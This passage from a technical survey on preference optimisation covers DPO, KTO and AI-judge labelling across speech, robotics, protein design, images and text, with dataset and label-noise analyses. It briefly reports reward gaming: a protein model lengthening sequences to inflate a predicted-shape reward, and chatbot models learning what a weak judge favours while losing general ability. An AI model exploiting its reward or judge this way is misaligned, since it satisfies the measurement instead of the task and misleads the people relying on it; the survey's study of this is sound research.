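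Not all of the improvement comes from DPO. The team also put target scores into the text prompts, and a model pretrained with these prompts but without DPO scored 8.25 for production quality, compared with 8.10 for the small DPO model. But the DPO model's rhythm was steadier. Fine-tuning on the preferred pieces alone lowered the production-quality score from 7.08 to 6.91.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) warns that evaluation becomes circular when the judge that supplies the reward also measures the result. The listening test makes this less of a problem for MR-FlowDPO. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) compares DPO with SFT on five automatic scores and finds slight gains on all of them, such as a rise in musicality from 5.64 to 5.75. Two of the five scores come from Audiobox-Aesthetics, the same family of predictors that Ziv and colleagues used for production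 quality. *DiffRhythm+* (2025), which trains a song generator with DPO, cites evidence that Audiobox scores do not always agree with human ratings, and relies mainly on a scorer designed for songs instead.

*VideoDPO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs for video in a similar way. Its OmniScore combines visual quality with how well the video matches the text, so that training targets both. Pairs with a clearer difference in score count for more. Liu, Wu and colleagues report substantial improvements in both qualities. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) treats VideoDPO as a representative example but notes that preference training for video diffusion models is often unstable and expensive. It also argues that a single label for a whole video is too coarse, and that labels should cover shorter stretches and separate aspects of the content.

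### Speech, robots and proteins: a test of the result

Some outputs can pass or fail a test. In *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, Kotoge and Sasaki (2025) trained a speech model to pronounce a Japanese word as *karai* when it means "spicy" and *tsurai* when it means "hard". The model outputs speech tokens, which another program turns into sound.

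GPT-5 wrote 5,000 sentences containing the word, and the speech model read each one aloud five times. Clips with the correct reading and the fewest errors, according to a speech recogniser, counted as desirable, and those with the wrong reading and the most errors as undesirable.

The model usually got a sentence right every time or wrong every time, so only 10.5% of the sentences produced both kinds of clip. DPO could use about 1,500 pairs, while KTO could use 9,000 single clips. The results for the female voice were:

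| Training | Data | Correct readings | Character errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 68.3% | 12.8% |
| SFT | 6,000 desirable clips | 67.4% | 11.9% |
| DPO | 1,500 pairs | 70.6% | 12.0% |
| KTO | Paired clips only | 65.4% | 6.6% |
| KTO | 9,000 single clips | 93.3% | 7.9% |
| Token-level KTO | 9,000 single clips | 94.9% | 7.5% |

With only the paired clips, KTO nearly halved the character errors but did not improve the readings. The large gain in correct readings therefore came from the additional data, which DPO could not use. This is strong evidence that single labels are useful in practice, though only for one ambiguous word. Results were similar for a Chinese character with two readings, which DPO read correctly 68% of the time and KTO with unpaired clips 83% of the time.

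Token-level KTO, the paper's own method, gives more weight to the most important tokens. It finds them by training one model on the correct labels and another on swapped labels, then comparing the probabilities that the two models give each token.

Three native speakers rated how natural the speech sounded on a five-point scale. The average was 4.09 for the original model, 4.17 for KTO and 4.21 for token-level KTO. The listening test did not include DPO.

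For a robot, the output is a trajectory, the whole series of actions in an attempt at a task. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied DPO's loss to pairs of trajectories with the same instruction and starting position. They scored each trajectory ζ with

$$R(\zeta) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\zeta) + \lambda_2 \prod_{i} e^{-C_i} + \lambda_3\, I_{\text{success}}$$

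The first term is the policy's log-probability for the trajectory. In the second, C_i is the cost of stage i, where a stage might be reaching for an object or lifting it. A language model writes the formulas for these costs, which can penalise collisions or wasted movement. The last term is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and the λs are weights. If a task has two stages with costs of 0.5 and 0.2, the product is e^(−0.7), or about 0.50.

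The software pairs the best-scoring trajectories with the worst, trains the policy on these pairs and collects new trajectories from it, so the training data is on-policy.

The evaluation on real robots used 30 tasks and 300 trials. GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for a version of DPO that compared individual actions and 32.3% for SFT. On familiar tasks, the figures were 67.5%, 50% and 45%. Success on a real robot is more direct evidence than a predicted preference. In simulation, GRAPE's relative improvement over SFT was 46% on one set of tasks but only 7% on another.

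The most expensive measurements come from protein design. In *Reinforcement Learning Guides Generative Protein Language Models* (2024), Stocco, Artigues-Lleixà and colleagues used a language model whose tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They used laboratory measurements of binding as feedback to design proteins that would bind tightly to EGFR, a receptor involved in several cancers.

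The team first fine-tuned the model on 500 relatives of EGF, a natural protein that binds to EGFR. Three of the six designs they tested from this model bound to EGFR. In the final round of training and testing, 16 of 22 did. The strongest had a dissociation constant of 5.5 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding), about eight times better than the best of the first six and nine times better than natural EGF. The team tested fewer than 100 designs in total.

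Six designs are too few for a reliable comparison of success rates, and testing more designs raises the chance that one will be exceptional. The paper also describes DPO as one of several ways to train on such feedback and reports a related experiment that used GRPO. It is therefore better evidence for learning from laboratory measurements than for DPO in particular.

That related experiment rewarded proteins whose predicted shape resembled a target. The model learned to produce longer sequences, which scored better but were unlikely to be biologically meaningful. Adding a length term to the reward solved the problem.

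### Speech and image questions: pairs built without a ranking

Researchers can also create preference pairs by assuming that one kind of output is better. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, paired a speech model's output with either a real recording or speech from a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS. They always marked the outside example as preferred. The table shows how many words a speech recogniser got wrong when it transcribed the output of one model, CosyVoice.

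| Preferred examples in DPO training | Word errors, LibriTTS | Word errors, SEED |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.87% | 4.27% |
| Real recordings | 4.59% | 6.33% |
| Speech from Qwen3-TTS | 3.27% | 2.60% |

Training towards real recordings made the speech less intelligible, probably because the recordings lose most of their advantage in intelligibility when the software converts them into the model's own tokens, as it must before training. Speech from Qwen3-TTS keeps its advantage after conversion.

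On a second model, GPT-SoVITS, DPO with real recordings raised the LibriTTS error rate from 9.5% to 18.1%. DPO with synthetic speech lowered that rate from 9.5% to 7.5% but slightly raised the error rate on SEED.

Two other methods, which score the preferred and rejected outputs separately, avoided most of the damage on CosyVoice. When trained with these methods on real recordings, the model had LibriTTS error rates of 3.7% to 3.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues had found that direct comparisons generally worked better for text, so the best loss may depend on the data. All these speech results come from automatic metrics.

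Models that answer questions about images can learn which answers are preferred without using the image. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 pairs from a dataset with AI-generated preferences. When they removed all the images from the training data, DPO worked about as well. Apparently, the model could learn from the text alone which answers sounded better.

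Their method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right)$$

Here q is the question, y_w is the preferred answer, m_w is the original image and m_l is a random crop covering less than 20% of it. Training should make the preferred answer more likely with the full image than with the crop. This comparison needs no human labels because the crop usually lacks the information that supports the answer.

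This loss looks like DPO's, but its two sides have different prompts, so the β log Z terms from DPO's derivation do not cancel. It is better understood as a practical way to make the answer depend on the image than as an exact application of DPO.

mDPO also includes the ordinary DPO loss and an anchor, a term that encourages the preferred answer's implicit reward to stay above zero. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 scored the answers from 0 to 6 and judged whether they contained hallucinations, here meaning claims that the image does not support.

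| Training | Bunny: score | Bunny: hallucination rate | LLaVA 7B: score | LLaVA 7B: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 2.19 | 57% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 2.14 | 65% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 2.39 | 54% |

Ordinary DPO made the larger model, LLaVA, hallucinate more. For Bunny, removing the image comparison from mDPO lowered the score to 2.36, and removing the anchor lowered it to 2.50. Using an unrelated image instead of the crop lowered it to 2.81, probably because the unrelated image was too easy to tell apart from the original.

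Experts rated Bunny's answers after mDPO as equal to or better than its answers after DPO in 89% of cases. On another benchmark, however, Bunny's answers covered 67% of the objects in the images after mDPO, down from 76% originally. Some of the drop in hallucinations may therefore come from mentioning fewer objects.

### Handwriting: a few human choices

*Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata, Mibayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small number of human labels to fine-tune image models. The researchers trained a separate diffusion model for each of four handwriting styles, starting with only 30 handwritten examples per style. Each model then generated 1,333 pairs of character images. One of the researchers chose the better image in each pair, looking first for stray marks, then at legibility and finally at style.

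In most pairs, the two images were too close in quality to rank or both too poor to use. Only 30 to 177 pairs per style remained, between 2% and 13% of the total. The team trained on these with Diffusion-DPO's loss, plus two terms for imitating the preferred images. Two students who did not know which model had generated each character then rated the results from 1 to 5.

| Style | Usable pairs | Readability, before → after | Match to style, before → after |
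|---|---|---|---|
| Etsuzan Tawara (a calligrapher) | 30 | 3.96 → 4.08 | 4.31 → 3.87 |
| Brush | 134 | 4.44 → 4.55 | 4.12 → 3.83 |
| Marker | 122 | 4.49 → 4.73 | 4.03 → 4.12 |
| Pen | 177 | 4.65 → 4.77 | 4.65 → 4.68 |

Readability improved in every style, but the two most complex styles were reproduced less faithfully. This fits the labelling criteria, which put legibility ahead of style. The gains are small and may come partly from imitating the preferred images.

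An automatic measurement is therefore not essential, but it makes much larger datasets practical and may sometimes be an adequate substitute for human choices. Ziv and colleagues collected 32,000 human-labelled pairs of music clips, then used automatic scores to choose 32,000 pairs from the same clips. Models trained on the two sets performed about equally well, with production-quality scores of 7.80 for the human labels and 7.90 for the automatic ones. But this comparison used only automatic scores, including two that were also used to choose the automatic pairs, so it may underestimate the value of the human labels.

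## Why is labelled preference data a bottleneck?

Collecting enough judgements is difficult. The labels also have to be reliable, the labelled outputs have to resemble what the current model produces, and the dataset has to include the behaviour developers want. Even a dataset with a million comparisons can fall short on any of these three requirements.

### The size of the datasets

The best-known public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Anthropic's dialogue collection has 170,000. For images, Lamba and colleagues report 851,000 pairs for Pick-a-Pic and 798,090 choices for HPDv2, the dataset behind the HPSv2 metric. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) extended HPDv2 into HPDv3, which has 1.17 million comparisons. They list Pick-a-Pic at 584,000 pairs, probably because they counted an earlier version.

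Datasets for a particular purpose are often much smaller. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) describes a collection of just over 7,000 human choices between images from powerful recent models. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which covers how AI agents handle private information, has 1,350 pairs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released Community Alignment, a set of chatbot comparisons by people in five countries that is intermediate in size, with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

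| Dataset | Outputs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv3 | Images | 1,170,000 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Images | 851,000 |
| HPDv2 | Images | 798,090 |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot answers | 233,319 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Chatbot answers | 170,000 |
| open-image-preferences-v1 | Images from newer models | over 7,000 |
| PrivacyAlign | Agents' responses | 1,350 |

The number of comparisons in a dataset understates the work, because each pair can need many judgements. Where Ma and colleagues collected new labels, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, an annotator had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly, drawn from a set that 20 professional artists had labelled. Published prices per label are scarce, but the hours can be estimated. If a judgement takes 30 seconds, ten judgements on each of 100,000 pairs would take about 8,300 hours.

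Large AI companies employ full-time annotators, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). They can also collect preferences from their users, as when ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers to the same question and lets the user choose the better one. This costs little, but some users click without reading carefully. The paper estimates how attentive each user is and filters the data accordingly, which improved the models trained on it.

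### How often people agree

When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time. They agreed 87% of the time when comparing PPO's summaries at its best and worst temperature settings, where the difference in quality was much larger and the right choice more obvious. Agreement therefore depends on how much the outputs differ in quality as well as on the annotators.

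Raw agreement can also be misleading when most judgements go the same way. People chose the high-temperature summary only 17% of the time, so two people picking at random in those proportions would agree about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is roughly 0.54 for the 87% figure and 0.28 for the 65% figure.

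The annotators for PrivacyAlign agreed on 78% of preferences, with a kappa of 0.61. They also marked whether each response left out something it should have included. They agreed on 76% of these labels, but kappa was only 0.12 because they marked just 16.5% of responses as having an omission, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 72%.

Human agreement varies widely across other datasets. It approached 80% in *TaP* (2025), a framework for building preference datasets. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2. Their stricter choice of annotators may explain part of the increase, but HPDv3 also mixes images from old and new models with good photographs, which probably makes many of the choices easier.

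For Anthropic's dialogues, agreement is about 63%. If every pair had one right answer and each annotator independently found it with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 75% to produce this much agreement, and about a quarter of the labels would be wrong. However, some of the disagreement must reflect real differences in taste, which more careful annotation would not remove.

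### What happens to ties

Sometimes neither output is better. The Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, so developers usually discard such pairs, which wastes the work of judging them. Llama 3's developers, for example, dropped pairs with similar answers before DPO (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). The handwriting study also discarded most of its pairs.

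Chen and colleagues tested how keeping ties in the preference data affects DPO. A translation model with 7 billion parameters generated 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie, in which the slightly higher-scoring one counted as preferred. Adding the ties lowered DPO's best scores on both translation test sets, and a similar experiment with Reddit summaries had the same result.

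The models trained with ties also stayed closer to the reference model, as expected from the DPO loss. If people are evenly split between two answers, the margin that matches their choices is zero, so DPO should keep the ratio between the two answers' probabilities the same as in the reference model.

The researchers then replaced Bradley-Terry with older models that include ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, an answer has to be better by a noticeable amount before a judge will choose it. If m is the margin and α is the threshold, then

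$$P(\text{preferred wins}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{other wins}) = \sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to ln 3, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. With a margin of 2, the better answer wins 71% of the time, the other wins 4% and they tie in the remaining 25%.

With this loss, ties no longer reduced quality. The models did about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs only, and the ties kept them closer to the reference model. The ties came from automatic scores, so it is unclear whether ties declared by people would have the same effect.

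### What wrong labels do to training

A wrong label reverses the direction of DPO's update for that pair. Suppose everyone would prefer the starch answer about stale bread, but 30% of labels are wrong at random. With many labels for the pair, the best margin would be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which would still favour the starch answer. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and a large model can learn the wrong labels too.

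SamS, β-DPO and PORT are all designed to cope with noisy labels. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped some of the labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data, then measured how often a separate safety model classified the trained model's answers as safe.

| Labels flipped | DPO | SamS | β-DPO | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 53% | 54% | 56% |
| 30% | 42% | 53% | 51% | 55% |
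| 40% | 38% | 46% | 47% | 53% |

The true error rates were probably higher than those in the left-hand column. If a quarter of the original labels were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would raise the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%. At 45%, the labels would be only slightly better than a coin toss, so the large differences that remain between the methods are striking.

PORT, the paper's own method, works on individual tokens, because even a bad answer contains many harmless words. It multiplies each position's contribution to the margin by

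$$w_t = \gamma\, e^{-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})}$$

F is the rank of a token's probability among all the tokens in the batch, scaled from 0 to 1, for the rejected answer (l) and the preferred answer (w). If the model gives the rejected answer's token a much higher probability than the preferred answer's, PORT treats this as a possible sign of a wrong label and reduces the weight. With the paper's settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weights range from about 1.1 to 2.0.

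A uniform weight of 1.5 would have the same effect as raising beta by half, so some of PORT's advantage may come from the larger effective beta and not from picking out unreliable tokens. The advantage also varies by model. With 30% of labels flipped on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, PORT had a win rate of 67.6% on Llama 2, compared with 64.8% for SamS. On the newer Qwen3-4B, both had win rates of about 54%, compared with 46% for DPO.

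Real labelling mistakes are not random, though. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) studied labels from a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained the probe on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. On Anthropic's data, its labels matched the originals only 57% to 62% of the time.

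They then trained five models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, separately on the probe's labels, the original labels and random labels. The table shows how often an AI judge rated the model trained on the probe's labels at least as good as the alternative, given as a range across the five models.

| Dataset | Alternative | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Original labels | 33–39% | 55–94% | 48–60% |
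| Nectar | Original labels | 19–38% | 37–99% | 36–55% |
| UltraFeedback | Original labels | 28–48% | 23–90% | 20–31% |
| Anthropic | Random labels | 57–71% | 43–91% | 64–98% |
| Nectar | Random labels | 61–76% | 14–50% | 70–99% |
| UltraFeedback | Random labels | 48–69% | 8–54% | 60–98% |

Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels best and that DPO suffers most. The bottom rows cast doubt on the result for IPO. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, all five IPO models trained on the probe's labels lost more often than they won against IPO models trained on random labels. IPO may therefore appear to tolerate wrong labels because it learns little from labels at all. In Zhu and colleagues' AlpacaFarm test, IPO's win rate was within a percentage point of DPO's on both models.

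The evidence on KTO, which its developers expected to resist noise, is mixed. Poor labels reduced KTO's performance less than DPO's for all five models on Anthropic's data and for four of the five on Nectar. On UltraFeedback, they reduced KTO's performance more than DPO's for all five.

Label smoothing is a simple remedy for DPO. It assumes that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and changes the loss to

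$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The loss is now lowest at a finite margin (ln 3, or about 1.1, when ε is 0.25). In Galatolo and Beloucif's test on their smallest model, this setting reduced the share of comparisons that the probe-labelled model lost to the original-label model from 63% to 40%, and raised the share it won from 17% to 25%. The rest were ties.

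### Why old pairs teach a new model less

A preference pair is most useful when the model might produce either answer. Suppose an old model wrote both answers in a pair, and the current model gives the rejected one a log-probability of −200, far below that of anything it normally writes. If training lowers this to −230 and leaves the preferred answer's log-probability unchanged, the margin with beta at 0.1 rises to 3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05. Despite the lower loss, the model's behaviour changes only if the update also affects similar text, because it almost never wrote the rejected answer anyway.

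DPO's original recipe avoids this by sampling both answers from the reference model before anyone labels them. But developers usually reuse public datasets, as Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge. Even fresh pairs can go out of date, because the policy changes during training while the dataset stays the same.

In image generation, preference data becomes outdated as models improve. HPDv2 includes no images from Stable Diffusion models later than version 2.0. Li and colleagues, who developed Linear-DPO, warn that training newer models on Pick-a-Pic or HPDv2 may make them worse. Even HPDv3 inherits many old images, so Li's team kept only its comparisons between real photographs and images from four recent models. That left 210,008 comparisons, or 18% of the total. Old images are less of a problem for weaker models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which improved by copying the images in Pick-a-Pic.

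In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that on-policy data improved a text model but did not make up for poor preferred answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model grading the answers. When the preferred answers were very good, replacing 10% of the data with the model's own outputs raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4. When the preferred answers were poor, the score rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Replacing 20% was no better than replacing 10%, and with the better data, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by about 2 points.

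### What a fixed dataset leaves out

DPO can only compare the answers it is given. If a dataset contains answers A and B but not a better answer C, the loss only ranks A and B. Pan and colleagues prove, in an idealised setting, that DPO leaves C's probability unchanged. In a real network, all answers share the same parameters, so training on A and B may make C more or less likely, but only as a side effect.

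Collecting more labels does not reveal a preference that none of the candidate replies reflect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model that generates the candidates writes only secular replies, annotators' rankings will not show that some people prefer a faith-based one, however many replies they rank.

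To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The range of the models' English answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled sets of four answers from a single model, an average of only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values.

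DPO and three other training methods could not learn the missing preferences from such data, even with answers from all 21 models, because the models were so similar. Changing the prompt worked much better. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", 60% of the sets included a traditional one, and all four training methods improved. Community Alignment uses this approach. An AI judge classified the values in the answers and was 80% to 91% accurate on examples whose values were known, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

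### Good examples matter more than bad ones

If the best answers in the dataset limit what DPO can learn, improving them should help more than changing the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues tested this by sorting five answers to each prompt into grades from best to worst. They then trained the Tülu 3 model on different combinations. On UltraFeedback prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Score |
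|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred answer raised the score by nearly 11 points, while changing the rejected one changed it by at most 3. Widening the gap in quality between the two while keeping the preferred answers the same raised the score by about 1 point. These results suggest that pairs with a large gap, which developers often look for, work mainly because their preferred answers are better.

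They also derive the policy that DPO aims for when the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If the rejected answers come from the reference model and beta is 1, π_l and π_ref cancel, and the best policy imitates the preferred answers. At the smaller values of beta that developers use, the exponent is larger, so the policy no longer imitates them exactly. Under a related approximation for small beta, DPO should again behave much like SFT if the model keeps generating fresh rejected answers during training. In the experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6 and SFT on the same preferred answers scored 35.8.

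Rafailov and colleagues had found the opposite for summaries, where fine-tuning on the preferred examples alone achieved little. This may be because their preferred summaries were not much better than what the model could already write. Pan and colleagues' best answers were far better, so the model had more to gain from copying them. However, a reward model graded those answers, and the results may differ when people choose the best one.

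### How many labels are enough?

The number of labelled examples needed depends on how good they are and how far the model has to change. Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 labelled pairs to train a probe, which then produced 50,000 labels. DPO on the probe's labels beat DPO on the 500 pairs alone for four of the five models, although for one of these the lead was only 0.4 points. DPO on 2,500 original labels beat DPO on the probe's labels for all five. This suggests that, for those four models, the probe's 50,000 poor labels were roughly as useful as somewhere between 500 and 2,500 original ones.

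Developers would also need fewer labels if they could identify the most informative pairs in advance, which is the idea behind active preference learning. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one version with online DPO, in which the model generates new answers throughout training. The software selected prompts for which the model's answers were most uncertain, then chose the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The paper compared this method with random selection, using the same number of labels.

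Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each round of selection and training took 20.2 times as long. The researchers suggest that the model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and their judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

They also found that a model can raise its win rate by learning what the judge scores highly, while losing general ability. With the weak reward model as judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting point while their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

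Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When the model was trained to avoid harmful answers, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with random selection but hardly at all with active selection. The results varied widely between runs, and some runs collapsed completely. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection preserved accuracy better on the harmlessness task, but random selection had the higher win rate.

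The study covers only one selection method and two datasets, and models above 7 billion parameters may behave differently. All the labels came from AI judges or reward models, which are cheap. If each label required an hour of a specialist's time, a slow selection method could still save money overall, but it would have to produce better models than random selection does.

### Which of these problems KTO solves

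KTO does not need pairs, which made far more clips usable in the speech study. It also works well when one label is much more common than the other. Ties are less of a problem because two equally good answers can both be labelled desirable.

Somebody still has to judge every output, and a good-or-bad label, unlike a comparison, depends on how strict the judge is. A strict judge and a lenient one may agree that the starch answer is better than the drying answer, but disagree about whether the drying answer is acceptable. PrivacyAlign allows a rough check, since its annotators judged responses both singly and in pairs. They agreed 78% of the time on whether a single response leaked private information, with a kappa of 0.56. The kappa for comparisons was close, at 0.61, but whether a response leaked information is a much narrower question than whether it was good.

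KTO does not solve the problem of coverage. If a chatbot never gives a religious reply, nobody can click thumbs-up on one. Feedback from a live product does have an advantage over most public datasets, because users are reacting to the model the company wants to improve, but this advantage fades once a new model replaces that one.

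## Can AI judges and automatic checks supply the labels?

Several well-known open models were trained with DPO on pairs that no person had ranked. Often a stronger model picks the better answer, but the label can also come from a reward model, a software test or a rule such as always preferring the larger model's answer. These labels are much cheaper than human ones, but they all still involve human judgement, usually at an earlier stage.

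| Source of the label | What decides which output is better | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | Its comparison or score | The judge's instructions and its own training |
| A reward model | Its score for each sample | The judgements behind the reward model's training data |
| The model in training | Its own verdict | The model's earlier training |
| Labelled pairs, slightly altered | The original label | The original labels |
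| Example answers | A rule that the example always wins | Writing or choosing the examples |
| Two models of different strength | A rule that the stronger model always wins | Benchmarks that show which model is stronger |
| Software tests | Whether the code passes | The problems and reference solutions |

### A stronger model compares the answers

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human labellers in RLHF with an AI judge. The term comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model compared answers using principles that people had written.

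*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, not counting annotator training or setting up the AI judge. The gap has since widened. Lambert puts the 2026 cost at $1 or more for a human preference and less than a cent for an AI one. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from an AI model.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. But combining human and AI labels does not always improve results. In one test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a model trained on both won 46% of comparisons with a model trained on human labels alone, after a correction for length.

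UltraFeedback (2023) made AI judging common in DPO. For each of about 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 scored four answers from a varied pool of models. Hugging Face then used these scores to train Zephyr with DPO and no human preference labels. Tülu 3 followed a similar recipe in 2024, with 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) put the cost of GPT-4o's judgements at about $10,000.

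Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise but low in bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset, whereas an AI judge may make the same mistake every time. Suppose people are evenly split between a short answer and a long one, but the judge picks the long one 80% of the time. DPO then trains the model towards a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39, in favour of the long answer, when the correct margin is zero. More labels from the same judge would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to zero.

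An answer's length is known to influence AI judges. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) also list its formatting and its similarity to the judge's own output as influences.

### A reward model ranks the model's own answers

In another common recipe, the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, usually five, and an existing reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. The data is on-policy, at least at the start of training, and nobody has to label it.

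In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that pairing the best answer with the worst brought no steady improvement as the number of samples per prompt grew, even though more samples should produce better preferred answers. They tested four Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback prompts and between 5 and 200 samples per prompt. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results got worse with more samples.

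To find out why, they picked seven answers to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each of the four models on all 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points better than pairing the best with the worst. Pairing two good answers, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%.

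The pairs of extremes had the lowest training loss but not the best results, which suggests overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be so unusual that the model can reject it without learning much about ordinary mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend taking the preferred answer from all the samples but the rejected one from a random five. They use the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. The approximation is rough, because if scores follow a normal distribution, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 averages about 2.7.

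With this rule, results generally improved as the number of samples rose to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results fell slightly after 100. With 400 samples, that model's win rate was 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the best-and-worst rule. An earlier project had reached 48.2% using the best-and-worst rule with five samples. The new rule prevents extra samples from making results worse, but using 80 times as many may improve them very little.

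### Giving the judge tools

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Anyprefer*, built a pipeline in which the judge can look things up. It works in a loop:

1. The model in training writes five answers.
2. GPT-4o ranks them with the help of tools, such as web search for text or an object detector for images.
3. The best and worst answers form a pair, and GPT-4o scores the pair's quality.
4. If the score is too low, the software revises the prompts for both models and tries again.
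5. DPO trains the model on the accepted pairs, and the new model starts another round.

The models included Llama 2 7B for text, LLaVA-1.5 7B for questions about images, a medical version of LLaVA, and OpenVLA for simulated robot tasks. The table shows their average benchmark scores, which are success rates for OpenVLA.

| Pipeline | Text | Images | Medical images | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
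| GPT-4o judge alone | 56.9 | 67.9 | 23.4 | 28.0 |
| With tools | 59.9 | 68.8 | 25.2 | 30.5 |
| With tools and retries | 61.0 | 69.6 | 30.6 | 40.5 |

Tools helped in every area, and retries helped most with medical images and robots. When people checked 200 hand-picked examples from the image task, the judge was 89.6% accurate with tools and retries and 67.2% accurate without them.

The medical results rely more on human work. The medical model could not write answers good enough to serve as preferred ones, so Zhou and colleagues took the preferred answers from the medical datasets' reference answers and only the rejected ones from the model.

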